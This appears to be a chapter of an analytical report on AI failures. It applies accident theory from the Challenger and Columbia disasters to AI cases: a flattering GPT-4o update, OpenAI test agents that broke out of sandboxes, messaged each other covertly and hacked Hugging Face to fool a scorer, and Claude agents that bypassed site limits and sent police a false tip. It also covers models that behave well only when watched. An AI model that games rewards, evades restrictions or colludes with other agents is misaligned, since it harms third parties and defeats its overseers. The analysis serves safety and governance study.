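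In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) think Perrow was right about complexity but wrong to treat accidents as inevitable in whole industries. Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated much lower, has always been dangerous. Leveson and colleagues argue that risk depends on how a system is designed. Air traffic control is safe largely because engineers made it loosely coupled, by dividing the sky into separate sectors and keeping aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. Developers can make similar choices about AI, for instance by requiring a person to approve an agent's changes before they take effect.

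Leveson also maintains that safety is a property of the whole system. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because the problem is in how the parts interact. Suppose the hospital has one program that moves appointments to quiet hours and another that sends staff home when few patients are booked. Each does what its developers intended, but together they fill the clinic with patients when there is nobody to treat them. Testing each program separately would reveal no fault. If nobody is responsible for how the programs work together, that is a governance failure.

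Diane Vaughan's research on the space shuttle shows how competent people can come to accept a danger. *Challenger* broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature at liftoff was 36°F. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan expected to find managers who had broken the rules, but she found from the records that NASA had a clear decision-making process and consistently followed it.

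Vaughan explains in *System Effects* that O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, but the warnings were hard to interpret. A flight with damage would be followed by one with little or none, which suggested that the engineers had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that they seemed unlikely to recur, while others happened so often that they came to look normal. Every safe return made the next launch easier to justify, and Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance. Senior officials knew about the damage, but they relied on the project's own engineers to tell them how serious it was.

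NASA's managers were competent by NASA's standards, so the test would have found nothing wrong if it had measured them against what their colleagues considered normal. The standard has to come from someone outside the organisation who has not grown used to the warning signs. AI developers may face the same problem, because models often cheat on tests without doing any damage, and a company that saw this every week could begin to treat it as routine.

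### Why the label matters

After *Challenger*, the official investigation put most of the blame on individual managers and poor communication. Those managers were transferred or retired early, and NASA rewrote its procedures and set up a new safety office. The office lacked the direct authority over safety staff that the investigators had recommended, and local safety teams still got their money from the programmes they were meant to oversee. In 2003 the shuttle *Columbia* broke apart after a piece of foam struck its wing. Foam had been coming loose for years, and NASA had come to accept that too.

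The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* concluded that no other corrections could be relied on to make the shuttle safer unless the way NASA was managed also changed. Better foam would have dealt with the immediate cause, as better O-rings had in 1986, but NASA would have remained just as likely to tolerate the next warning sign. One organisation's history cannot prove a general rule, but it shows how much harm a wrong diagnosis can do.

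Santoro draws a related distinction for AI, between failures caused by bad information and failures of the AI system itself. He argues that confusing them leads people to blame the wrong party and fix the wrong thing. If a targeting database lists a school as a military site, a better model will not help, because a person using the same database would make the same mistake. Equally, retraining staff will not fix a model that draws absurd conclusions from correct data. He recommends that every investigation examine both the information and the system. His distinction is narrower than the one between technical and governance failure, since bad information may result from either.

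A governance failure can also defeat many technical safeguards at once. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safeguards that each fail 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail at once only one time in ten billion. But safeguards can share a weakness, such as a developer's unwillingness to accept the "safety tax", the extra cost or lost performance that safety requires. If there is a 5 percent chance that a company under pressure will switch off all ten, the risk that they all fail is at least 5 percent, and adding an eleventh that the company could also switch off would barely change it.

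Whether a failure is labelled technical or governance affects who has to answer for the harm, so the people involved have reasons to dispute the label. Bovens and 't Hart, in *Revisiting the study of policy failures*, observe that calling something a failure is never neutral and often becomes part of a search for culprits. Encyclopedia.com's *Normal Accidents* recounts how Lake Peigneur in Louisiana drained in seven hours after an accident involving an oil rig and a mine beneath the lake. The two companies blamed each other, and neither examined how their operations had interacted. AI developers will similarly tend to describe a failure as technical and unforeseeable, while their critics call it negligent. Logs and repeated tests can show whether the system did what its developers intended, but determining whether governance failed requires records of who received which warnings and who had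 the power to act on them.

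## Three incidents tested against the distinction

Three recent incidents are documented in enough detail to show how the test works in practice. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test of the agents' hacking ability. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including sending the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Most of the facts come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which have reasons to prefer some labels to others, although outsiders supplied some of the facts in the second and third cases.

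### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that when the company updates a model in ChatGPT, it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow its published rules for model behaviour, and that users like. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI also tried to make better use of the model's memory of each user and to train it on fresher data.

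OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from a few days earlier, says the update was meant to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and work better across a variety of tasks. Instead, the updated model agreed with people too readily. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as a model single-mindedly pursuing human approval, for instance by exploiting its evaluators' quirks rather than giving better answers.

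OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while two new signals each score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If one new signal makes up 20 percent of the reward, the honest answer still scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If both are added at 20 percent each, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68. A developer who tested the two changes separately would find nothing wrong. OpenAI describes only one new signal, so the real interaction must have differed in detail.

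Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers who had spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. They did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, but none of the tests required before release measured it.

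The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judged such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same feedback it had just added to the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a more flattering model will do well both in training and in the test. The testers' unease was the only evidence against the update, and OpenAI decided to launch because users had responded well.

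OpenAI released the update on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as the company had expected. That night OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so if its encouragement led even one in 100,000 to make a serious mistake, that would be 5,000 people. Nobody knows the real figure. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made this problem much worse. But the evidence is anecdotal, and the problem existed before the update.

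OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good.

The update was a technical failure because the model did something its developers' own rules discouraged. It is less clear whether governance also failed. In hindsight, OpenAI has called the launch "the wrong call", but at the time it had good results from several kinds of test and a vague complaint from some testers. A company that held back every update with an unfamiliar tone would release very few.

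OpenAI's failure to test for sycophancy is harder to excuse. The company knew that sycophancy was a risk and was adding a reward that could plausibly encourage it. Its staff could have written a few hundred prompts in which the user is wrong or about to do something foolish, then compared how often the old and new versions agreed with the user. That would probably have taken only days. A competent decision-maker would have asked for the comparison once the testers said something seemed wrong. Although the quick withdrawal limited the damage, the episode was therefore also a governance failure.

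### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into it while taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a weakness in software. In each task, an agent must prove that it got in by retrieving a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated computers, and expected them to work alone and without internet access.

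Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Its training had already rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused trouble. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software library obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs and found that agents had probed their surroundings for forbidden shortcuts increasingly often as training went on.

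The test then put these agents under heavy pressure. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that had been solved. One explanation is that agents with solvable tasks could finish them and had less reason to look for another way. This is simpler than the explanation suggested in Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), that the agents were highly motivated to solve the hardest tasks. OpenAI had also given some agents far more room to reason than its customers get, and the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to join the discussion.

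OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies four kinds of misaligned behaviour. The agents hacked their reward by trying to cheat on the test. They persisted with tasks that looked impossible. They communicated without permission by leaving each other messages on an internal system they all used to get software. They also adopted goals from one another. For example, one agent recognised that it should not harm a real company's systems and paused. Another agent then gave it the go-ahead and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

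METR and Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most took no part in the messaging, but more than half of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack. Some agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

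The attack made no difference to the agents' scores. Within hours of making contact, they had found a way to produce the right flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, which OpenAI's version did not do. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, but agrees that many agents kept going for days after they had the flag because of what they believed about the scorer.

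This is reward-seeking based on a false belief. It also complicates the common idea that stricter scoring discourages cheating, because these agents behaved worse when they thought the scorer was strict. They had no honest way to pass, and the imagined check gave them a reason to attack more systems instead of submitting the answer they had.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, read a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI had received several warnings by then.

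| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Tried to get round internet restrictions during training, and began leaving each other messages | OpenAI reports no response at the time |
| Late May | Reached the internet | An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Moved through the internal network during a test | An alert went off, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue |
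| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the system they had been using to communicate | Staff found that agents had taken control of it, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Got back onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face | Nobody noticed |
| 19 to 21 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure | An alert led staff to stop the tests, link them to Hugging Face and tell the public |

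Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were involved until 20 July, nine days after they first broke in.

OpenAI ran the tests without several of its usual safeguards. This was partly deliberate, because a filter that blocks hacking would stop OpenAI from measuring how well a model can hack. The agents also lacked the standing instructions that commercial models receive, and no second model reviewed their riskier actions. In later experiments, OpenAI found that its commercial set-up could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding systems.

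OpenAI had less reason to leave out monitoring, which can run without changing the ability it watches. The company already had a system that reads agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitor. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

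OpenAI's technical report treats the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. But people at OpenAI could have known about all three beforehand. The makers of ExploitGym had suggested that some tasks might be impossible. In May, an agent that could not complete a training task as given had tried to attack the system through which agents later got out. A few weeks after that attempt, a team had noticed the messages.

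Whoever approved the restart on 7 July had good reason to expect agents to find another way to misuse the system, because agents had already found more than one in six weeks. OpenAI can fairly say in its defence that nobody had known about the flaws the agents used to get out. After the July outage, its staff also closed the route they had found and told the software's maker about it, as a competent security team should. But whoever approved the restart could at least have switched on the monitor first.

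No single person seems to have had all the information. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff who handled the June alert traced it to agents using an improvised message board. Yet the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know that the board existed, or did not understand why it mattered. They could have found out by asking colleagues. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, while its shorter account, published the same day, says that they "should" have.

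The intrusion was therefore both a technical and a governance failure. The agents did not do what their developers intended, and a competent person with authority over the tests would have stopped them on 27 June or, at the latest, kept them switched off on 7 July. The finding of a governance failure relies on OpenAI's own account, because its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded its safeguards and response from their investigation. A company is more likely to understate its mistakes than to exaggerate them, so a fuller record would probably not make OpenAI look better.

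On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. It also paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model with access to tools that is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve its restart, and is training agents to report a broken task or stop safely. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, a nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the incident, and OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

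### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's cases did much less damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four groups: exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data behind a fee or an access control, and bypassing limits on a web-fetching tool. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

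Anthropic attributes most of this to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes a test in which an unreleased model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. Several times, when the copy failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model went to the agency's real website and submitted the real form. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. It could not click through a local government's property map, so it found another way to get the data from the map's server.

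Some of the cases look more like ordinary mistakes. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that in one test Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to stop just before submitting a form. It submitted the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

The false tip doesn't fit the pattern of persistence either. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form there, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page did not describe a suspect. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not cover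 forms in general. Anthropic interprets the transcript as Claude producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after it was submitted, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the police published the story before Anthropic's report on 9 October. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

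Anthropic was already looking for related problems during those 72 days. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. A partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were not. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

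These searches were for break-ins, and a model that submits a false tip through a public form has not broken into anything. The real-time safeguard described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 1 September, had a similar limitation. It blocks models that aggressively probe or escape a test environment, or that get onto the internet unexpectedly, but the model that wrote the tip was supposed to be online.

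Mint quotes an expert who suspects that leading AI companies have had other incidents they have not detected or disclosed. That is speculation, but Anthropic's record makes undetected incidents plausible. Its first search missed a break-in, and the false tip came to light more than two months after the model sent it.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and stopped the automated process that produced the tip. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that the company is also changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. Anthropic also briefed the White House and notified every government agency involved.

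The cases of persistence were technical failures, since Claude got around restrictions that its developers had set. The false tip was also a technical failure, but only because the definition includes intentions that nobody wrote down. Claude broke none of its listed rules, and a person with the same instructions might reasonably have asked whether sending sample text was all right. The greater fault was in the design of the task, which sent a model to random live pages and let it submit whatever it wrote.

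Someone planning that task could easily have foreseen the problem. Many web forms go to people who act on them, such as doctors, employers and the police, and a program that visits enough random pages will eventually find one of these forms. A rule against submitting forms would have taken almost no effort, so the decision to run the task without one fails the test, even though there had been no earlier incident to learn from.

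Anthropic's later handling was a clearer governance failure. By 30 July it knew that its models had done damage on the internet during evaluations. A competent manager would have asked which other automated processes could act on real websites, and either switched them off or restricted them. The process that had produced the tip ran for another 60 days. After Anthropic found the tip, it took nine days to tell the police. It had other agencies to notify, but a false lead in a murder case could waste investigators' time or point them towards an innocent person. A phone call on the first day would have removed that risk.

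Anthropic is right that the effect was minimal, but that was because the spam filter on the police website caught the tip. The company's own safeguards did nothing to prevent harm. Officials have not explained why the filter caught the tip.

### Sources of pressure and the cost of prevention

The three incidents are less alike than their labels suggest.

| | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face intrusion | False tip |
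|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of pressure | A training reward based on users' ratings | Training that rewarded shortcuts, then tasks with no known solution | Little direct pressure; an open-ended instruction |
| Warning before the harm | Testers' unease | Alerts and sightings from late May | None known |
| Time until the company noticed | 2 to 3 days | 8 days from the first break-in | 72 days |
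| Cheapest likely prevention | A test for sycophancy | Keeping the test off until monitoring was running | A ban on submitting forms |
| Technical failure | Yes | Yes | Yes, but minor |
| Governance failure | Yes, soon corrected | Yes, repeated | Yes, mainly after the event |

In the GPT-4o case, the pressure came entirely from training, and OpenAI could remove its effects by restoring an older version. The Hugging Face agents were under pressure twice, first from a training process that reinforced cheating and then from a test that many of them could not pass honestly. The intrusion is the best of the three examples of strong optimisation leading capable systems to act dangerously. The false tip is a poor example because there is no sign that sending it earned Claude a higher score. Anthropic's other cases are better examples, since training a model to finish tasks could plausibly make it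 reluctant to stop, but the company has not shown that this was the cause.

In each case, the governance failure would have been easier to prevent. A sycophancy test might have delayed the GPT-4o update by a few days, whereas nobody knows how to choose reward signals that never encourage flattery. If OpenAI had stopped ExploitGym in June, it would have lost one set of results. The intrusion led to weeks of paused training and a large investigation, and OpenAI has yet to show that it can train the persistence and cheating out of its models. Anthropic could have banned form submissions with one sentence in the instructions, but Claude does not always obey such instructions, so blocking submissions in software would have been safer.

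These measures would have cost more than they appear to in hindsight. OpenAI's on-call staff presumably see many harmless alerts, and would have to stop work for every alert to be sure of catching a serious one. If stopping a test costs $5,000 and one alert in 200 is serious, the company would spend $1 million for each serious incident it prevented. That is probably still less than the cost of what happened in July, but it is not trivial, and every false alarm would delay a manager with a deadline.

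Easy measures are also narrow. A ban on forms does not stop a model from getting round a paywall, and a test for sycophancy will not detect other unwelcome traits. A model that reliably stopped when it could not do a task properly would have avoided most of Anthropic's cases and probably the attack on Hugging Face, including behaviour that no manager had thought to forbid. OpenAI is trying to train such models by rewarding agents that correctly identify a broken task. That reward is also a proxy. Whoever sets it must be able to tell a broken task from a very hard one, which OpenAI still cannot do for the 198 tasks that no model had solved, and an agent that learns to call hard tasks broken would be rewarded for giving up.

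## What makes a setting high-stakes

Claude's false murder tip did little harm because a spam filter caught it. If Claude had been on an ambulance service's website for the same task, an invented emergency might have drawn a crew away from a real one. The same mistake would have been far more dangerous in that setting.

A setting is high-stakes when errors can have severe, widespread or irreversible effects. The harm a fault does also depends on how fast the system acts, how many copies are running, how soon people notice the fault, and whether anyone is trying to make the system fail.

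### How the features multiply harm

A rough estimate of the harm a faulty system does before anyone stops it is

expected harm = decisions per hour × failure rate × harm per failure × hours until someone stops it

Suppose a shop's pricing program makes 1,000 decisions an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong. Each mistake costs £20, and staff notice after ten hours, so the shop loses £200. If the program had the same failure rate but was ten times as fast, each mistake cost ten times as much and staff took ten times as long to notice, the shop would lose £200,000.

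A setting is higher-stakes when its errors cannot be undone. A bank can reverse a mistaken payment and use the complaint to improve its software, so it can tolerate finding some faults after release. When an error could kill someone, developers need to find the fault before the first serious error, when they have the least evidence.

The faster a system acts, the more errors it can make before anyone can react. *AI as Normal Technology* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025) mentions the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Automated high-speed trading probably played a part, and regulators responded with new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far. A halt gives trading programs less time to do damage, though it doesn't make them more accurate.

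Copies of one model share its weaknesses, whereas a hundred doctors make different mistakes. Suppose 100 copies each run a power station, and each has a 0.8 percent chance of failing at its task. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail together is about one in 100 million. If they all fail on the same kind of task and always get the same kind at the same time, the chance that all 100 fail together is one in 125. The average number of failures is 0.8 in both cases, but an electricity grid that can cope with losing one power station may not survive losing 100.

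Slow feedback lets a fault continue for months or years. The medical software company Epic sold hospitals a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that it seemed accurate in internal tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. Missed cases are hard to spot at the time because patients can get worse for many reasons, so someone has to compare the alerts with later diagnoses. The delay has been longer with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do.

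When a system has opponents, its average failure rate is a poor guide to risk. If a program fails on one input in a million, ordinary users will rarely meet that input, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. The attacker's search is also optimisation, and it selects for the system's errors. The search need not be sophisticated. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test in which eight US Marines got past a program trained to detect them. Some turned somersaults, some hid under a cardboard box, and one pretended to be a fir tree.

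### Why pressure is strongest where errors cost most

Extra performance is worth most where a great deal depends on the result. If a better model raises the annual return of a $10 billion investment fund by a tenth of a percentage point, the fund earns another $10 million a year, so it can spend millions looking for that improvement. A bakery that uses a model to plan its flour orders cannot spend that much. Much of the money pays for more optimisation, such as longer training, larger searches and selection among more candidates. Competition adds to the pressure to optimise, since a trading firm gains little from being the second to spot a bargain.

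This incentive is strongest in war, because the loser may not get another chance. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, launched an "AI-first" programme, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) traces to three memoranda of 9 January. Hegseth told commanders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he also ordered regular measurements of how fast the Pentagon deploys AI, and called barriers in testing and evaluation "operational risks". Deployment speed is a proxy for military advantage, and one of the easiest ways to deploy faster is to test less.

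In medicine, a more accurate diagnosis can save a life, and a hospital with a long waiting list has good reason to adopt a promising program early. In AI research, a company whose models speed up its own work benefits in every later product. The stakes in AI research are high because a model that writes training code or grades other models' answers could pass its faults on to its successors. It may also have access to valuable systems. OpenAI's agents, for example, took control of part of the company's research infrastructure.

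High stakes don't always lead to haste, though. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious, became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety was partly responsible for these outcomes, although four companies are a small sample. It is also much easier to trace a crash to a car's maker than to trace social harm to a recommendation algorithm.

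### Low rates over many opportunities

If each opportunity to misbehave carries the same independent chance p, the chance of at least one case in n opportunities is

1 − (1 − p)^n

The first two rates in the table are the cheating rates Gray Swan measured for GPT-6.2 Astra and the two Claude models. The third is a rate a developer might aim for.

| Rate per opportunity | 10 opportunities | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
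|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 8% | 55% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 4.1% | 34% | 98% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

At a rate of 0.8 percent, an organisation is more likely than not to see at least one case within 100 opportunities. Most cases would do little damage, but if one in 100 were serious, a serious case would become more likely than not after about 8,700 opportunities. An agent that met 100 opportunities a day would reach that number in three months.

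Real failures are not fully independent. If a model cheats only on certain kinds of task, a user who never sets such tasks may never see it cheat, while another user sees it constantly. The table is therefore a better guide to a large, varied deployment than to any one customer's experience.

### What a clean test record proves

A system that passes every test may still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

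p ≈ 3/n

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20. After 300 tests with no failures, a developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 percent at that confidence level. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure. If each test takes an agent an hour, 30,000 tests need more than three years of running time, though many copies of the agent can run them in parallel.

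Under this rule, the more widely a system will be used, the more testing it needs. If a company plans to use a system a million times and wants to be confident of less than one failure on average, it needs a failure rate below one in a million. Showing that takes three million tests without a failure, about three times the planned number of uses.

Those numbers hold only if testers recognise every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, a perfect record puts an upper bound of about 6/n on the true failure rate, so the developer needs twice as many tests to reach the same bound. The tests must also be independent. Running one scenario 1,000 times shows how the model behaves in that scenario but gives little evidence about others. Even a perfect score on 25 different scenarios, the number in Gray Swan's benchmark, would rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent across scenarios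 of that kind.

Most importantly, the tests have to be a fair sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. This is hard in war, where nobody can rehearse thousands of real strikes, and with a model that can detect tests. If a model behaves perfectly in every test it detects, and it detects 90 percent of them, only 3,000 of 30,000 tests provide evidence about its behaviour in use. The upper limit on its failure rate then rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. If it detects all of them, more testing of the same kind is useless.

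A developer can also spoil a good test by retraining a model after each failure until it passes. This optimises the model against the test, so a pass no longer shows how it would do on new cases. The developer then needs fresh tests, which are expensive to make when each has to resemble real work.

### Choosing the best of many systems

An organisation that compares several systems and buys the top scorer is doing best-of-n sampling on systems instead of answers. The winner is likely to be better than average, but its score is also likely to have benefited more from luck.

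Suppose 20 diagnostic programs each get 90 percent of cases right, and a hospital tests each of them on 100 cases. By chance alone, the best score will be about 95 percent on average. If the hospital buys the program with that score, it will believe the program makes half as many mistakes as the others, even though it makes just as many.

If the programs really differ, part of the winner's lead is genuine, and the earlier formula for a proxy with independent error gives the proportion. The hospital can estimate that part by retesting the winner on cases that weren't used to choose it. This takes little work compared with the first round, because the hospital has to test only one program.

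Selection also weakens the rule about clean records. A program with a 3 percent failure rate has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 100 tests. If 20 such programs take the tests, the chance that at least one passes them all is 62 percent. A buyer who reads only that program's report will see a perfect record and may not know about the other 19. The same problem arises when a company trains many versions of a model and releases the one with the best safety results.

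### Whether systems must first prove themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a dangerous system would reach a high-stakes role. They argue that organisations hand over consequential decisions only after a system has proved reliable in less critical work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it rather than put it in charge of a factory. The well-known story of a machine that consumes the world's resources to make paperclips leaves out these earlier trials.

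Much of the historical evidence suggests that high-stakes fields adopt new methods slowly. One review examined about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, in areas such as criminal justice and child protection, and found that most relied on simple methods that were decades old. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because each round of trials could be only slightly more ambitious than the last. Using a system in minor roles can also test it on a large number of real tasks, which laboratory tests lack. A popular product may handle 30,000 tasks in minutes.

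Epic's sepsis program supports their argument less well. They cite it to explain why hospitals adopt complex models slowly, but it had passed a test that measured the wrong thing, and hospitals were already using it on patients when its failures came to light.

Trials in lesser roles remove clumsy systems much more effectively than they remove systems that behave well because they expect someone to grade them. Suppose that 90 percent of candidates are sound, 9 percent are clumsy, and 1 percent behave well only when they believe they are being watched. Each trial catches nine out of ten clumsy systems and none of the last group. After three trials, only one in 10,000 of the remaining systems is clumsy, but the share that behave well only when they believe they are being watched has risen from 1 to 1.1 percent. The starting shares are invented, but any trial that such systems can reliably recognise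 will have this effect.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. They may be right in the long run, since developers can inspect a model's internals, an advantage the model does not have over them. For now, the method of planting opposite beliefs cannot show that a model is free of deception, even when it finds none.

Trials can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. An early trial is a much weaker safeguard for an agent that can write software and reach the internet than for a robot on its way to a shop.

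Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and unusual dynamics. That is reasonable for one essay, but it excludes a setting in which errors kill people directly and rivals compete intensely. The Pentagon's main AI platform, the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose and plan strikes. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the Pentagon's own data, now some years old, show that Maven identifies objects correctly about 60 percent of the time.

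The US military had tried AI on a smaller scale first. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) analyses the military's early experiments in Somalia and finds no evidence that AI reduced civilian harm. A trial protects people only if someone measures the results and is willing to stop using the system when they are poor.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation.

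The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US target database still listed it as a military site. Commercial satellite images show that the school was separate from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. The US Government Accountability Office criticised its deficiencies in 2020.

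Staff loaded the site into Maven with its old label, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but Maven reduced much of the work to minutes. Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why.

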